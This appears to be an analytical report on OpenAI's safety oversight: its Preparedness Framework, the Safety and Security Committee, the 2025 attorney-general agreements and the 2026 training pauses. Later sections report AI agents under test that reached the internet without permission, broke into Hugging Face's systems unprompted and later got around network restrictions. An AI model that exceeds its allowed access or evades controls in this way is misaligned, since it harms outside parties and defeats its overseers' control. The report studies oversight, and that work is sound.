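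| Fast track | For urgent risks, at the Preparedness team's request | For urgent risks, with no team named | No announced change |

### One model, step by step

Suppose OpenAI trains a model that may be able to help a beginner make a known biological weapon, and plans to release it to the public. That ability would put it at the High level. Under the 2025 text, people can stop the model at these points:

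| Stage | Who can stop it | Who can overrule the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Executives, who must halt it if the model reaches Critical capability and OpenAI has not yet specified adequate safeguards | The board |
| Deciding whether the framework applies | The SAG in unclear cases, by requiring a review | Executives, who can decide without the SAG |
| Capability tests | The SAG, by asking for a deep dive | Executives |
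| Review of safeguards | The SAG, by finding them inadequate | Executives, by accepting the remaining risk |
| Decision to release | Executives | The board |
| Oversight by directors | The board, by reversing the decision | Nobody else named in the framework |
| After release | Executives or the board, by restricting or withdrawing the model | The board, if executives made the decision |

In this example, the training stage probably raises no problems, because a model at the High level needs only security controls during development. The SAG then has three chances to object, and the executives can go ahead anyway each time. It isn't clear that they can properly override the SAG's "final determination" that a model needs review. However, another clause lets them make decisions without the SAG's participation, and the text does not reconcile the two provisions.

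The executives choose the SAG's chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. If five members think the safeguards are inadequate and the chair disagrees, the SAG could still recommend release. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, but nothing requires the chair to report a minority opinion.

The board can stop a release that the executives have approved, but the framework sets no waiting period between the executives' decision and the launch. If the executives approve a model on Monday and launch it on Tuesday, the directors have a day to find out, ask for the test results and meet. The SSC shares the authority to delay a release, but it can use that authority only if it hears about the model in time.

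There are good reasons for giving executives the decision. They can weigh a small risk against a large benefit, such as better tools for doctors, and everyone knows whom to blame for a bad choice. A staff group with a veto could block a release indefinitely without answering for the lost benefits. The clause that lets executives act without the SAG also lets them withdraw a dangerous model at once. The objection is that executives receive most of the credit and revenue from a launch, while other people would suffer much of the harm.

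A rough calculation shows how much it could matter whether the SAG can veto a release or only advise on it. Suppose a model is dangerous, the SAG notices this 70% of the time, and executives follow its warnings 80% of the time. The directors examine half of all models before launch, and when they do, they also notice the danger 70% of the time and stop the release. The dangerous model then gets past the SAG and executives in 30% + (70% × 20%) = 44% of cases and past the directors in 1 − (50% × 70%) = 65%, so it reaches the public in 44% × 65%, or about 29%, of cases. If the SAG had a veto and the directors had to examine every model, the figure would be 30% × 30% = 9%.

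The percentages are invented, and the calculation is too optimistic about both arrangements because it treats the two groups' mistakes as independent. Both groups would read reports based largely on the same tests. If the testers miss a danger for lack of time, the SAG and the directors will probably miss it too, whatever their powers.

### The testing of GPT-4o

OpenAI's testers had very little time before the company released GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, in May 2024. The 2023 draft was in force at the time. *The Washington Post* reported that July, citing three anonymous sources, that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests for catastrophic risk to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. One source said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release, and added, "We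 basically failed at the process."

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the newspaper that the tests had taken one week. The person said this was enough time to complete them, but the schedule had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking how it did the work. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff. The spokesperson said the company had run extensive internal and external tests and had initially held back some of the model's audio and visual features to continue its safety work.

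OpenAI could also point to longer testing by outsiders. In its answers for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it said that more than 100 external testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before release. That doesn't contradict the report that the preparedness tests took a single week. The outside testers tried to provoke many kinds of unwanted behaviour, while the preparedness tests measured whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe and could still have been left to the last few days.

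The 2023 draft should have prevented this. Under its schedule, staff would have tested early versions during training and used the last week only to confirm what they already knew. OpenAI has not disclosed what earlier preparedness testing it did on GPT-4o. The draft was five months old at the time, and some difficulty with a new procedure is normal. OpenAI's August report on the model rated it medium risk overall, which allowed release under the company's own rules. But the short testing period made the ratings less trustworthy, because testers with a week and a fixed deadline have less chance to follow up a strange result.

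The deadline also illustrates what Aghion and Tirole mean by urgency. The executives chose the launch date and had the final decision on safety, so anyone who wanted another week had to ask them. No board committee could offer a second opinion, because OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, about two weeks before it created the SSC.

### NASA after Columbia

NASA had the same problem with its safety staff, and a public inquiry examined it in detail. On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The shuttle's design rules did not permit foam to strike the vehicle, but foam had struck it on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. During Columbia's last flight, engineers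 asked for pictures of the wing, and managers decided against getting them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that NASA's safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for money and could not carry out detailed analyses of its own, so cost and schedule could easily influence its judgement. The safety representatives at meetings about the foam strike had said little. The board also found that the programme had granted itself more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and that more than a third of these had gone ten years without review.

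The investigators recommended an independent technical engineering authority. It would be responsible for the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could grant waivers from them. It would decide what counted as an anomaly and check independently that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

OpenAI's procedure differs from the investigators' proposal for NASA on nearly every point. OpenAI's executives are responsible for "resourcing" the framework's implementation, so the SAG and the testers depend for funding on the people whose plans they assess. The executives also decide whether to accept a model's remaining risk, which is the closest equivalent to granting a waiver. The SAG is most like the proposed authority when it decides whether the framework covers a model, which resembles deciding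 what counts as an anomaly. However, OpenAI might make that decision without the SAG, whereas NASA's programme could not have bypassed the authority.

NASA adopted much of the recommendation but soon changed its form. In 2003 it set up an engineering and safety centre with its own budget, so it could run tests without asking a programme for money. By 2005 the agency's chief engineer was giving selected engineers authority over particular technical standards. Michael Griffin, who became NASA's administrator that year, then moved much of this authority to the heads of the agency's field centres, partly to strengthen the centres' engineering departments. By 2007 NASA had written rules that separated technical authority from programme management and gave people a formal way to record and appeal disagreements.

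The arrangement was tested in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the accident. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed the launch because foam on another part of the tank might come off. Griffin overruled them. He accepted some risk of losing the shuttle, but thought the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if inspections found damage. Scolese and O'Connor agreed that the crew could shelter there and did not appeal, but they put their objections in writing. The shuttle flew in July and returned safely.

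Even this much stronger system therefore let one executive overrule the safety officials. It was still better than in 2003, because the objection came from senior people outside the shuttle programme and reached the administrator, who had to answer it openly. The SAG's chair could settle a similar dispute at OpenAI inside the group, and the public might never learn that anyone had objected.

The separation also weakened over time. In 2017 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that officials in engineering and safety roles were responsible for parts of NASA's programme for a new rocket and crew capsule while also overseeing that work for the agency. The auditors warned that this exposed the officials to pressure over cost and schedule, and cited the Columbia investigation. NASA only partly agreed with the auditors' recommendation to separate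 the roles.

The shuttle flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew. Nobody can tell how much the new authority contributed, because NASA also redesigned the tank and began inspecting the shuttle's heat shield in orbit. There is also a limit to what OpenAI could copy, because "sufficiently minimize" is much vaguer than a rule that no foam may hit the wing. Everyone can see when a manager needs a waiver from the foam rule, but an executive who interprets "sufficiently minimize" generously doesn't have to ask for one. Giving the SAG sole power over exceptions would achieve little unless OpenAI also wrote standards precise enough for people to recognise an exception.

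## The 2025 agreements with the Delaware and California attorneys general

OpenAI's board created the SSC in 2024 and could have weakened or abolished it on its own. That became harder in October 2025, when OpenAI made promises about the committee to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI needed both officials' cooperation because either could have gone to court to oppose its restructuring.

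### Why two states had a say

In Delaware, where OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit, the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a charity is meant to help. A charity has no shareholders who can sue directors for neglecting their interests, and its beneficiaries are often too large or vaguely defined a group to sue on their own behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity".

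California became involved because the nonprofit has its headquarters and charitable assets there. State law makes California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, responsible for supervising charities that operate in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. His authority to regulate the directors of a Delaware corporation is less clear. In a May 2025 letter to him, OpenAI (2025) listed the scope of his authority among the questions that opponents of the restructuring had raised.

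Jennings opened her review in October 2024. That December, OpenAI proposed that a new public benefit corporation run the business and that the nonprofit fund work in health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the plan would have ended nearly all oversight of the business by the attorneys general, who supervise it mainly through the charity that controls it. Under pressure from both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

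OpenAI and Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. Both officials agreed not to oppose the restructuring, though neither endorsed it, if OpenAI kept a list of promises. The list is nearly the same in both documents.

### The terms that concern the committee

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|
| Position of the SSC | It remains a committee of the nonprofit's board |
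| Releases | The SSC can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
| Chair | The chair is not a director of the business, but may observe all meetings of its board and committees, and receives the safety information that board receives |
| Duty of directors | On safety and security issues, directors of the business may consider only the mission |
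| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, will not sit on the business's board |
| Notice | The attorneys general hear in advance of significant changes in governance, including any material change to the SSC's authority |

OpenAI's 2024 announcement gave the committee authority to delay a launch "along with the full board", which left unclear whether the committee could act alone. The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General (2025) settles this. Under its terms, the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt a release, and the board's agreement is not required. The committee can halt a release even if the model meets the requirements of the Preparedness Framework.

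The committee's authority to stop work before a release is less certain. It oversees safety in "model development and deployment" and can require "mitigation measures", which could include changes to how staff train or test a model. But the strongest measure in the text is halting a release. If its authority goes no further, the committee can't stop a training run or prevent employees from using a model.

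OpenAI also agreed that the nonprofit and the business would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. This could matter more than the power to halt, because the business would need approval before acting. But the right is to be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, and OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the board's written consent of 15 September 2024, which sets out the committee's powers. If the committee previously reviewed only the releases that executives considered major, the contract may require no more than that.

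The business's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, requires directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. This rule also covers the SSC's decisions. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain calls the rule the most important concession the attorneys general obtained.

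This rule is weak because it governs directors' reasons. A director who wants to release a risky model doesn't have to mention profit. She can argue, perhaps sincerely, that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful competitors and that it can't do so without revenue. OpenAI has also not explained publicly which issues it counts as safety and security.

### What changed from 2024

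Before the restructuring, the nonprofit's board controlled the management of the whole business and could have stopped a release without a special committee or a contract. The 2025 restructuring ended that general control but left the nonprofit with authority over safety and the power to choose the business's directors. So the agreements mostly preserved a power that the nonprofit already had and that OpenAI had proposed to remove.

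The agreements made the committee more secure. In 2024 the directors could have reversed their decision about the committee's authority at their next meeting without telling anyone outside the company. Now they must notify the attorneys general before materially changing that authority. OpenAI must also send the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta any material amendment to the contract between the nonprofit and the business. OpenAI's memorandum with that office stays in force until both sides agree in writing to end it.

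The right to notice does not give the attorneys general a veto, though. By promising to give notice of changes to the committee's authority, OpenAI implied that it could still make them. The attorneys general could reply that OpenAI had promised the committee "will continue" to be able to halt releases, and a court might have to decide which reading was right. California's memorandum sets no minimum notice period for such a change, although it requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the business's mission, or a material reduction in its own special rights as a shareholder.

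The agreements protect the committee's powers more than its members. California's memorandum names Zico Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring, but it doesn't fix his term, the size of the committee or the expertise its members need. The nonprofit's board, which includes Altman, could replace him with another director who does not sit on the business's board. It would have to notify Jennings beforehand only if a new chair counts as one of the "significant changes in corporate governance" that require notice. The risk of being replaced might make a chair hesitate to make unpopular decisions.

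The agreements also don't cover Microsoft, because the SSC oversees only OpenAI and the companies it controls. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now last until 2032, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview recorded in November 2025 with Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who campaigned against the original restructuring plan. If the SSC halted a model, whether Microsoft could still offer it would depend on licence terms that the companies have not published in full. California's memorandum doesn't mention the joint deployment safety board, which would be the obvious place to settle such a dispute.

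### Who can enforce the terms

The attorneys general can sue OpenAI for breaking its promises, or sue the nonprofit's directors for failing in their duty to its mission. OpenAI agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would hear disputes under the California memorandum, so it would have difficulty arguing that those disputes belong in Delaware.

Bonta's promise not to object also depends on OpenAI having given his office accurate and complete information. If it did not, he could in theory challenge the restructuring itself, since he reserved all his rights. A court would be reluctant to undo it now, because investors put another $122 billion into the company in March 2026.

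Whitmer said that holders of at least 2% of the shares might also sue on the company's behalf if its directors put profit before safety. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% is worth about $17 billion. If OpenAI were listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million could be enough under Delaware law, so many more people could sue. Investors rarely have a financial reason to demand that their company delay a product, but some of OpenAI's employees, who also own shares, might demand a delay.

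The SSC has no clear way to enforce its orders. If the business ignored one, the nonprofit could sue under the contract between them, but the nonprofit's board would presumably have to authorise the case. The nonprofit could also dismiss the business's directors, but most of the nonprofit's own board members are among them.

| Event | Would it break the agreements? | What someone would have to prove |
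|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a model that the SSC has halted | Yes | That the SSC gave the order |
| The board cuts the SSC's powers without notice | Yes | That the change was material |
| Executives release a model without consulting the SSC | Probably | That the unpublished contract required approval |
| The business's board receives a safety report and the SSC's chair does not | Yes | That the report existed and he did not get it |
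| Executives withhold a safety report from both boards | Not the term on the chair's information, which covers only what the business's board receives | That another duty required them to share it |
| The SSC approves a dangerous model to protect profits | Yes | The members' motives |
| The SSC approves a dangerous model by mistake | Probably not | That members were careless as well as wrong |

Executives are unlikely to defy the committee openly, which would be the easiest breach to prove. If they want to release a model, they would do better to persuade the committee or tell it as little as possible, and the agreements are weaker against both. Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to make the committee record its reasons for important decisions. Such a record would at least help a court tell whether a decision came from a bad motive or poor judgement.

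### Two boards with nearly the same members

When the restructuring closed, eight of the nonprofit's nine directors also sat on the business's board. One of them, Larry Summers, has since left. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to both boards. On 9 September Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board, but he is only a non-voting observer at the business. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors now sit on both boards.

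The OpenAI Foundation linked Christiano's appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, acknowledges that his appointment met the requirement for a second separate director about six weeks before the deadline, but calls this the bare minimum. Jennings had asked for two directors who were not on the business's board, and Christiano's appointment satisfies that request.

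The appointment fits the California wording less well. The memorandum states that "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair will serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI wrote in its account of the structure that a second director would "transition" to that role. Both phrases suggest that someone already on the two boards would leave the business's board, but OpenAI recruited a newcomer and left every existing overlap in place. The effect on the overlap is small, because moving one of the ten directors would have left eight out of ten on both boards.

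Unless the membership has changed in some other way, three of the SSC's five members are still directors of the business: Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, are not.

Not For Private Gain argued that if most directors are loyal mainly to the business, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss the business's board is effectively meaningless. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked how it would protect the nonprofit's independence.

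The rule that directors may consider only the mission is a better defence than the one OpenAI gave. A director who serves both the nonprofit and the business must ignore shareholders' interests when considering a release for either, so her legal duties don't conflict, at least on safety. They conflict more on subjects such as lobbying, which the rule does not explicitly cover.

But a director can still feel commercial pressure that the law requires her to ignore. Shareholders can dismiss directors of the business by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This threat is fairly weak. The nonprofit held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, so if it opposed a dismissal, about 90% of the other shares would have had to favor the dismissal for it to pass (66.7 ÷ 74). Microsoft held roughly 27% and could have blocked a dismissal by siding with the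 nonprofit.

Directors' other business interests are a more serious concern. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. One of them, D'Angelo, is on the SSC, and his company Quora is a major customer of OpenAI. The agreements require most directors of the business to be independent, but the business's board decides whether an outside interest could compromise a director's judgement. This gives the board far more discretion than the ban on outside fees for audit committee members does.

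The nonprofit also has a great deal of money at stake. Its shares and rights to further shares were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If halting a model reduced that value by 1%, the nonprofit would lose about $1.7 billion, about forty times what it provided in grants that year. It stands to receive significant additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, and Not For Private Gain fears that this will bias the SSC towards speed. However, the directors can't keep the nonprofit's money for themselves, and an owner with a 15-year horizon has good reason to avoid a disaster that would ruin the company.

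### Where the committee and the states get their information

As an observer, Kolter can hear the business's directors discuss a launch and read the papers they receive. This is better than relying on separate briefings, because executives would have to mislead the whole board to mislead him. But executives still supply much of what the board sees and could leave a failed test out of the papers.

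Whitmer warned that it would be "a big failure mode" if four volunteer directors had to do the committee's work without staff. Almost a year later, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help oversee the business, although it had hired people to run its grant programmes. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization", an odd description given that the nonprofit's committee can halt the business's releases. He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny that the nonprofit has an oversight role.

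Under the agreements, the business must give the nonprofit staff, research and access to models free of charge when the nonprofit reasonably needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. For the SSC, this comes close to the guaranteed funding that an audit committee has, except that the nonprofit's board, rather than the committee itself, sets the amount. Employees on loan from the business would also be less independent than people the committee hired itself.

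The attorneys general depend on OpenAI for information too. Senior staff of the business must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum doesn't require meetings with the SSC, whose members should know most about safety decisions. Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the transactions that need 21 days' notice, and model releases aren't among them. Whitmer regards the scheduled meetings as a minimum and thinks OpenAI would find it hard to refuse a request for more.

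The business must report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission, but it had not published its first report by September 2026. The agreements don't require the report to cover the SSC's work.

### Whether the states will act

Both attorneys general are elected, and their successors may care less about OpenAI or have fewer lawyers to spare. California's attorney general may also want to avoid a fight with OpenAI because the state benefits economically from having the company there. The memorandum opens by crediting OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year for the state's economy, and OpenAI's first promise in it is to keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the business in California.

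Both officials have so far treated the matter as still open after October 2025. Jennings told the *Financial Times* that month that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". In November 2026, Bonta sued both the nonprofit and the business over a cyberattack by OpenAI's AI agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but he used unfair competition and public nuisance laws that also apply to companies with no such agreement.

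A stock market listing may test the agreements next. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner, and the campaign Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the SSC's contractual rights would survive a listing. As of September 2026, the campaign knew of no amendment to the business's certificate of incorporation since the restructuring. The nonprofit controls the business only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board may decide to give up.

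## The 2026 training pauses and the committee's public record

California's memorandum confirms that the SSC can halt a release, but no case of it doing so is publicly known. The committee may have delayed or changed releases in private. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and held back a model called Astra over its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Each decision gave the company a chance to tell the public what the committee had done.

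### What Kolter has said

A few days after the restructuring, Zico Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). He would not say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

Kolter's word, "request", is weaker than "halt", which the memorandum uses. He may not have intended a difference, since a committee that can halt a release seldom needs to do more than ask. He also said that the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had. If so, the committee had held those powers for about a year by then, long enough to use them on several models.

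Kolter's refusal to answer is weak evidence about whether the committee has ever intervened. If he answered "never" one year and declined the next, people would conclude that it had, so he can keep a veto secret only by declining every time. Confidentiality is also reasonable because employees speak more freely when their doubts won't appear in the press, and the papers may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. But a yearly count of the releases the committee changed, such as three out of twelve, would expose neither the doubts nor the weaknesses, and Kolter didn't offer one.

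He was more open about the subjects the committee considers, which include weapons and cyberattacks, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. One of his examples was an AI agent that accidentally gives away data after reading malicious text that an outsider put on the internet. The committee's first publicly known emergency, nine months later, began instead inside OpenAI's own research systems.

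O'Brien also interviewed Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a small AI policy group that has criticised OpenAI. Calvin thought Kolter was a good choice and was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. But he said nobody yet knew whether the commitments would have any effect in practice.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack another company.

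OpenAI's 21 July announcement of its part in the incident contains the best public evidence of what the SSC did that summer. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was introducing strict controls on its research systems "at the cost of research velocity", and that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the controls and their effects. Staff had linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in only the day before, so either the briefings had begun almost immediately or OpenAI was describing briefings it planned to hold.

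Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". On 28 July, OpenAI said it would take the finished review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

The committee was therefore involved early, but OpenAI did not explain what its oversight consisted of. The members might have chosen the investigators, questioned witnesses and insisted on changes to the findings, or they might have only listened to a weekly summary. A briefing about controls that staff are already putting in place is closer to a weekly summary. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but did not mention the committee or say whether the promised review with it had taken place.

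OpenAI's leaders added little in public. Fortune reported that Greg Brockman, the company's president, avoided journalists' questions about the incident at a round table on 23 July, saying the investigation was still going on. That was a reasonable answer four days after OpenAI detected the activity. According to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), Kolter had made no public comment on that summer's incidents by 10 September, and OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. The claim needs some caution because the article was posted by a user on a Chinese news site and doesn't give its source.

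What the committee knew before 19 July matters more, because that was when it could have prevented something. OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after the agents disrupted one of its systems. The leaders handling it did not understand what the earlier observations meant. The tests resumed after staff made repairs, and the break-in followed within days.

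OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs. That seems unlikely, since the people running the response didn't understand the signs themselves. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nothing happens when neither the principal nor the agent knows the facts, but at OpenAI the tests went ahead.

Even if the committee had been well informed, it might have lacked the authority to act. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so there was no release for the committee to halt.

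### The first pause

OpenAI stopped some of its research almost at once, but took about four weeks to describe the pause in full. In its 18 August announcement on pacing model development, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and decided case by case what could resume. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

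The dates were unclear even to reporters. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not reply when asked when the slowdown had begun. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described the pause as something OpenAI was about to do, although the company's text put it in the past. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, later dated its start to late July. At a security conference in the first week of August, some of OpenAI's technical staff had mentioned slower testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

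OpenAI attributed the decision only to "we", without naming an executive or mentioning the SSC. According to ABC News, Altman wrote the same day that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". He meant that OpenAI would not wait for competitors, so his remark doesn't reveal who inside the company made the decision.

The committee probably knew about the pause while it was happening, because the briefings OpenAI announced on 21 July covered the new controls "and their impact", and stopping training was a large part of that impact. The members may have demanded the pause, agreed to it beforehand or heard about it the next morning. OpenAI's announcements are consistent with all three possibilities.

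Deciding to end a pause is often harder than deciding to start one, because every extra week is expensive. On 26 August the largest run was still on hold while staff gathered evidence from smaller ones. OpenAI restarted it two days later and disclosed the restart on 1 September in its announcement about the path to Astra. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place by the time the run restarted, but not who had confirmed this. In August OpenAI had promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it". It did not publish the names or job titles, so outsiders can't tell whether a restart needs the SSC's approval.

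### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra was the better test of the committee's authority, because OpenAI did intend to release it. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI announced this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

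On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release, but judged the protections sufficient. It initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. CNMO科技 reported that Astra came out in the first days of September, about four weeks after the original warning.

This looks very much like what Kolter described in 2025, a release that waits "until certain mitigations are met", but it also looks like executives following their own policy. Under the framework, Critical capability requires safeguards during development as well as before release, so the finding of 6 August gave OpenAI's managers a reason to stop unprotected work whether or not a director had asked them to. The SSC may also have influenced the outcome much earlier, if it helped shape that policy.

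Neither the August announcement nor the September one mentions the SSC. The omission is most striking for the judgement that Astra was safe enough to release, because a first release at the highest danger level is the clearest case for the committee to use its right to approve safety decisions. The members may have examined Astra for days and approved it, and OpenAI may have seen no need to mention this. CNMO科技 wrote that the committee had the final say on releases, including Astra's, but that doesn't show that the committee used this power.

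The delay may have made Astra safer, although the published results can't show by how much. OpenAI tested its models with prompts designed to get around their restrictions on cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which OpenAI built to imitate the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual protections tried to break into forbidden systems in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. Because these figures compare two different models, outsiders would need results for Astra itself on 6 August and again at release to measure the effect of the delay.

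They would also need to know when OpenAI had planned to launch Astra. If the executives had always intended a September launch, the delay had little effect on their plans. If they had wanted to launch in mid-August and the SSC refused, that would be the first known case of the committee overruling them.

### The second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, an agent being tested again got around the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI disclosed this five days later and paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in less than three months, as Kahn reported. The company acknowledged "a gap in our controls over network restrictions" and said it would resume training only after checking that it had closed the gap and trying again to break its own defences.

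The incident casts doubt on the decision to restart the run in August, even though it may have been unrelated to that run, because OpenAI had cited its new security requirements as the reason for going ahead. OpenAI has not said whether the SSC approved the restart or was never asked. If the committee approved it, it relied on controls that turned out to be incomplete. If it was never asked, the company resumed its largest training run without consulting the directors responsible for safety.

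Micah Carroll, a staff member with the title "RSI Preparedness Lead", gave the clearest public explanation of the second pause. RSI usually stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Carroll wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped" until OpenAI had strengthened its systems. Inference means running a model, so the pause went beyond training. Kahn quoted no statement from Kolter or any other director. OpenAI does not appear to have announced when the second pause ended.

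| Decision | Date in 2026 | Who decided, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | Role of the SSC in OpenAI's announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter controls after the break-in | By 21 July | The company | Received regular briefings |
| Review of the incident | July and August | The company, with outside advisers | Oversaw the review |
| Two-week pause in training | From late July | "We" | Not mentioned |
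| Pause in Astra work that lacked new controls | 7 August | "We" | Not mentioned |
| Restart of the largest training run | 28 August | "We" | Not mentioned |
| Judgement that Astra was safe enough to release | 1 September | "We" | Not mentioned |
| Second pause in training | Announced 25 September | The company, through a technical report and a staff member | None in the statements Kahn quoted |

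In July, when AI executives were demanding more information about the break-in, OpenAI twice said publicly that the SSC was overseeing its review. Its August announcements didn't mention the committee, although readers would have found it just as reassuring to learn that independent directors had ordered a pause. The omission is some evidence that the committee didn't order one, though OpenAI may also have preferred to take the credit itself.

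The pauses would be poor evidence of the committee's strength even if its members had voted for them. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and OpenAI's executives had strong reasons of their own to stop, because another attack would have brought lawsuits, angry customers and probably new laws. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the committee and the executives very likely favoured the same option, so work would have stopped whichever of them had real authority.

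Their interests were more likely to differ over when to restart training and when to launch Astra. By then the immediate alarm had passed, and waiting was still expensive. OpenAI had written of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Minutes of the SSC's meetings from the last week of August would therefore be more revealing than anything from July.

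### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to Xinhua. He sued on 16 November.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta bases his claims on the unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on breach of the 2025 memorandum. In the opening paragraphs, he treats the nonprofit and the business together as "OpenAI" and blames them for testing dangerous models "without proper oversight". He doesn't single out the SSC there, although its job is to oversee safety in model development. He could still use the memorandum's promises as evidence of what OpenAI had told the state about its oversight.

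The California Attorney General had practical reasons to choose these laws. His announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards. His *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is most specific about releases, but the models that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. To show a breach, he would probably have had to prove what the business told the committee, or what an unpublished contract required. He can support the claims he chose with what OpenAI told the public and what its agents did.

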